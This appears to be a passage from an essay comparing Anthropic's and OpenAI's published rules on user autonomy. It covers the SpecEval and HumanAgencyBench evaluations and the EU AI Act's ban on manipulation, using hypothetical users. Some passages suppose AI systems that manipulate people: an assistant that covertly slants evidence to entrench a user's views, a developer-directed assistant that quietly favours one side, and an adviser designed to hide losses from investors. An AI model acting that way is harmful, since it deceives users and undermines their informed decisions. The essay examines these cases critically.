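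| Rule | What it rests on | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: reliance that the person would endorse | Endorsement | Keep the reminders | Stop, if he would object | Keep helping |
| Anthropic: no misleading selection of facts | Means | No conflict | Stop the slant | No conflict, since she knows |
| Anthropic: encourage independent thinking | Openness | Let her reconsider | Show him the other side | Perhaps offer the other side |
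| OpenAI: support reflection without deciding for the user | Endorsement | Remind her, then accept her choice | Tell him what he missed | Answer her request |
| OpenAI: be objective unless someone explicitly asks otherwise | Means and accuracy | She has asked | Stop the slant | She has asked |

### When the rules conflict

Suppose Chloe says she wants to hear only arguments for her faith. Under the Model Spec, this is an explicit request for a perspective, so the assistant should provide it. Under the constitution, writing persuasively for someone who has asked for it isn't lying, because nobody takes the result for Claude's own opinion, though Claude may add a note saying so. But the aim of encouraging independent thinking is a reason to include opposing arguments. Anthropic has no rule for deciding between these considerations, so one Claude model might give only the arguments she asked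 for while another adds an atheist's reply.

Under either document, her request for one side doesn't extend to inventing quotations or praising an argument that doesn't work. If she later asks whether her argument is any good, the rule against sycophancy applies again.

It is harder to decide how long such a request lasts, for example whether Chloe's request in January for a defence of her faith still applies when she asks about the historical Jesus in June. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI told the model to lean towards treating earlier context as still relevant where that is plausible, taking into account how much time has passed. As Mowshowitz summarizes the 2026 guidance, the model should not overgeneralize from a user's history and should, where possible, use what it knows "silently or naturally". Using history silently makes conversation smoother, but if an assistant misused Ben's history this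 way, he would see no sign of it.

A different rule applies to Ana. A later instruction from the same person normally supersedes an earlier one, so if she asks for reminders on Sunday and says "stop reminding me" at dinner, the assistant should stop. If she only says "One steak would hardly matter," she hasn't given an instruction, and the assistant can answer with a reminder. But she can't arrange in advance for the reminders to continue until the morning after she cancels them, because her later message would cancel that arrangement too. A company that sold an app for keeping resolutions could give her that delay, since developers' instructions outrank users'. This is reasonable if the company explains it when she signs up.

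The same ranking creates a problem for Ben. Developers can also ask the model to take a perspective, and users often can't see what a developer has told it. If a campaign group built an assistant and instructed it to favour evidence against nuclear power, the request for a perspective would be explicit, but Ben wouldn't have made it. OpenAI's promise not to allow its models to be used for manipulation should rule out the worst cases, but it's less clear whether it rules out a mildly slanted assistant with a neutral name. The Spec's test of whether anyone asked for a perspective is weaker than a test of whether Ben did, because a developer's permission isn't Ben's informed consent.

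Mowshowitz's main criticism of the 2026 revision is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so neither the model nor a reader learns what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The angry email illustrates this, since almost everyone agrees that it is worth a second look. It doesn't help with a person who has renounced vegetarianism while calm and can't quite say why.

### Whether models follow the rules

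A rule against slanting Ben's evidence helps him only if his assistant follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a test of 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' published rules. The researchers generated prompts for each statement, collected a model's answers, and had the same developer's models judge whether the answers complied. They found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent. It is hard for a developer to dismiss failures found by its own models, but a judge with the same blind spot as the tested model will pass answers it should fail.

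OpenAI has published its own test of how well its models follow the Spec. OpenAI says the set of prompts is small for such a broad document and consists of simple, everyday scenarios. Ben's question about the reactor is also an everyday scenario, but the slant in the answer would appear only in an account with a history.

### HumanAgencyBench

*HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), which tests 20 models, is the most direct attempt to measure whether assistants respect people's autonomy. It defines human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting in their environment, and divides support for agency into six dimensions.

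For each dimension, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate queries from the researchers' instructions, a few handwritten examples and a randomly chosen social setting, such as a person deciding between two job offers. It then rated them, and the researchers kept the best 2,000. To avoid near-duplicates, the researchers sorted these into 500 groups of similar queries and took the most central one from each group.

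Another model, o3, scored the answers. Each answer starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault on a list, with a minimum score of zero. In one test, a statistics student asks for help understanding a result without having it explained directly. Claude 3 Haiku explained it anyway. It lost 7 points for giving the answer, 5 for a method that required no thought from the student, 4 for asking no guiding questions and 2 for suggesting no further learning, which brought its score to zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked a question and proposed a small experiment, and it scored 10.

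| Dimension | What the simulated user does | Average score | What it could reveal about Ben's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Leaves out crucial information | 12.8% | Nothing, as his question is clear |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Puts an unusual value ahead of a benefit such as money | 41.6% | That it goes along with him, which earns points |
| Correct Misinformation | Sends a paragraph with one false claim in it | 30.7% | Whether it corrects his errors, but not what it omits |
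| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 38.7% | Nothing |
| Encourage Learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 30.5% | Very little |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 37.2% | Nothing |

The mean of the six averages is about 32 percent, which Sturgeon and colleagues call low to moderate support. Anthropic's models did best overall and scored 60.7 percent on deferring important decisions, against 21.2 percent for OpenAI's. But Anthropic's models came last on avoiding value manipulation, with 23.3 percent against 56.2 percent for Meta's, because they more often steered users back towards conventional benefits. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones.

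Together, two of the dimensions reward an assistant for acting much like a weak paternalist, who corrects people's facts but accepts their values. That suits Ana, whose commitment is unusual among her meat-eating friends, and Dev. But these dimensions don't penalize Ben's assistant, which accepts his values and tells him nothing false. An assistant that quietly kept every user's view fixed could do well on value manipulation without losing points elsewhere for it.

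The benchmark has no dimension for entrenchment, partly because of its format. Each test is a single query with no history, and the scorer gets only one answer, so it can't detect when an assistant gives supporters and opponents of nuclear power different facts. Sturgeon and colleagues expect that many effects on agency are too subtle and slow for a benchmark like theirs to measure. A seventh dimension for entrenchment would have to compare the answers given to users on opposite sides of an issue.

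People also disagree a good deal about what supports agency, which an average rating hides. When 468 people rated 900 of the answers, the agreement between o3, the automatic scorer, and their average rating was 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The agreement between one person and the average of the others was only 0.32, so o3 matched the average opinion better than a typical person did.

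### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of "materially distorting" people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. DLA Piper (2025) also lists a requirement that the technique cause them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

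The European Commission published guidelines on the ban on 4 February 2025. They break the ban into conditions that must all be met for it to apply, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The guidelines show how the Commission interprets the law, but they are not binding, as Wiggin notes.

The rest of the article suggests that "distorting behaviour" doesn't require a person to start behaving differently, because it compares their decision with the one they would have made without the technique, not with their past behaviour. This is the no-assistant baseline again. If Ben votes against the reactor in a local referendum, but would have voted for it after reading a fair mixture of evidence, his assistant has changed his decision even though his opinion has not changed.

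He would still have a weak case. A hypothetical investor would have a stronger one if she kept her savings in a failing fund because its AI adviser was designed to hide bad news from customers who might sell.

| Condition | Ben | The investor |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Doubtful, if the slant is a by-product of memory and training | Yes |
| Appreciably impaired ability to decide | Probably | Yes |
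| A decision she or he would not otherwise have made | Perhaps, if he votes | Yes, each time she considers selling and doesn't |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Hard to show | Yes, she loses her savings |

The ban plausibly applies to the investor, even though her behaviour also stays the same. So the obstacles to applying it in Ben's case are the kind of technique and the harm, not his unchanged behaviour. The ban is less likely to apply to Ana and Chloe, since Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* describes it as aimed at covert influence, and both of them know what their assistants are doing.

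However, requiring a decision leaves a gap. If Ben never votes, campaigns or writes to anyone, his opinion is entrenched but hasn't distorted his behaviour. The investor would also have a weaker case if the adviser had kept her so content that she never thought about selling. A court could ask whether she had made any decision at all, and her lawyers would have to argue that she would have made one if she had seen the bad news.
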